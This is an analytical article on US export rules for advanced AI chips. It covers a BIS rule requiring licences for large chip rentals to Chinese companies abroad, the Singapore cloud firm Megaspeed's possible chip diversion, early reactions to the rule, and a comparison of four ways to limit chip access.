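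Chinese companies can also still rent advanced chips in a third country more easily than they can own them there. BIS has applied a presumption of denial to Chinese companies that want to put their own chips in a third country, but it reviews applications to rent the same chips to them case by case. The January 2026 H200 rule, published in the Federal Register, had already required Chinese buyers to screen remote users, but only for chips sold under that rule.

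### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia within a few years. Its chips are relevant to the new rule because some may have gone to China, and Chinese companies may have rented others that stayed outside China.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says that some of the chips may have been sent to China. Epoch AI estimates that possibly more than 100,000 H100 equivalents are missing from Megaspeed's data centres, which also suggests diversion. In 2025 the US Commerce Department and the Singapore police were investigating the company. Nvidia said that year that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to think anyone was diverting its chips.

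Johnson reports no official finding that Megaspeed broke the law. Missing chips suggest that it may have, but a researcher can overestimate how many chips a company received or overlook a building where it keeps them. Nvidia's visits are not conclusive either, since Nvidia stood to lose a large customer and a visit on one day does not show where the chips were a month later.

Before November 2026, Megaspeed could generally have rented chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company for remote use without breaking the law. The same rental now needs a licence if it is above 12 million TPP. Treating all of Megaspeed's Chinese business as smuggling would therefore exaggerate the evidence of lawbreaking. But Chinese companies could use more computing power than a count of smuggled chips alone would suggest.

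Whether Megaspeed needed a licence also depends on who owns it. Johnson calls it a Chinese company. If its ultimate parent is in China, it has needed a licence for advanced chips since 2023, wherever it put them, and the sales may have been illegal. If it is Singaporean, it could buy them freely until the new rule. Officials would have to establish ownership from share registers and contracts, because inspecting a server room would not reveal it.

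The case also affected the politics of the rule. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive shortly before BIS published it, after press reports about, among other things, his ties to a Megaspeed associate. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But Wiley describes it as "long-awaited", and a 132-page rule was probably not written in a few days.

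### First reactions

Congress had been pressing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to do more about chips reaching China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as "an important step". He added that America's most advanced AI chips are not for sale to China, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). That is true of the newest chips, but BIS had approved licences covering nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers since the previous December.

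Singapore's government was reviewing the rule on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Singapore has more to lose than most countries because its companies own and finance data centres across the region and now need American approval for their chips at home and in three neighbouring countries.

Industry lawyers focused on what companies would have to find out about their customers. Morrison Foerster expects major consequences for cloud companies, chip designers and factories, and suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Gayed offers investors a more optimistic interpretation, arguing that the exemption for American companies favours Nvidia's biggest customers in five fast-growing markets.

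The rule may also have been meant partly as leverage with Beijing. President Trump left for China on the day BIS released it and was due to meet Xi Jinping on the day it took effect. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), notes that he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. If the rule is partly leverage, Washington could relax it a few months after a data centre has given up its Chinese customers to comply.

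### Country, order, destination or customer

BIS has now tried or considered four different things to limit, and each leaves different routes open.

| What officials limit | Main route it closes | Main route it leaves open | What officials need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country total (2025 framework) | A very large build-up in one country under ordinary licences | Spreading purchases over many countries, or renting from validated companies | Every licensed chip in the country, and which ones have left or failed |
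| Size of order (March 2026 draft) | A large cluster that nobody has reviewed | Splitting an order among shell companies | Which buyers have the same owner |
| Destination (five countries) | Unlicensed shipments to known smuggling hubs | Moving to another country, or using an American front company | Where the chips are after delivery |
| Customer (12 million TPP) | Large rentals by Chinese companies abroad | Small rentals from many data centres, or hiding behind a local customer | Who is paying for the computing power and who is using it |

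A country total is the easiest to calculate, since BIS issues the licences itself, but it counts a hospital's chips and a smuggler's chips the same way. The destination requirement gives officials a chance to reject the smuggler. It works only until smugglers move their trade to a country it doesn't cover, perhaps the Philippines, where a buyer without Chinese owners still needs no licence. The commerce secretary can then extend the requirement to the Philippines, but the first shipments may already have gone.

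The limit on customers most directly addresses American officials' worry that Chinese developers will use advanced chips. It is also the hardest to enforce. BIS can count servers in a building, but the evidence about customers is in the cloud company's contracts, payment records and usage logs. A Chinese developer can ask a trading company in Dubai to open the account. The data centre's operator then has to spot signs such as a new customer with six employees paying for 3,000 H100s and logging in mostly during Shanghai working hours.

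This resembles the arrangement of the 1990s, when the US government relied on computer companies to identify military buyers among the customers they wanted to sell to. Cloud companies have better information than those exporters had because they deal with their customers every day. They can also cut off a customer's access at once, but they lose the rental income if they do. BIS could make the check more reliable by requiring outside auditors to sample customer accounts, much as it planned in 2025 to require outside assessors for data-centre security.
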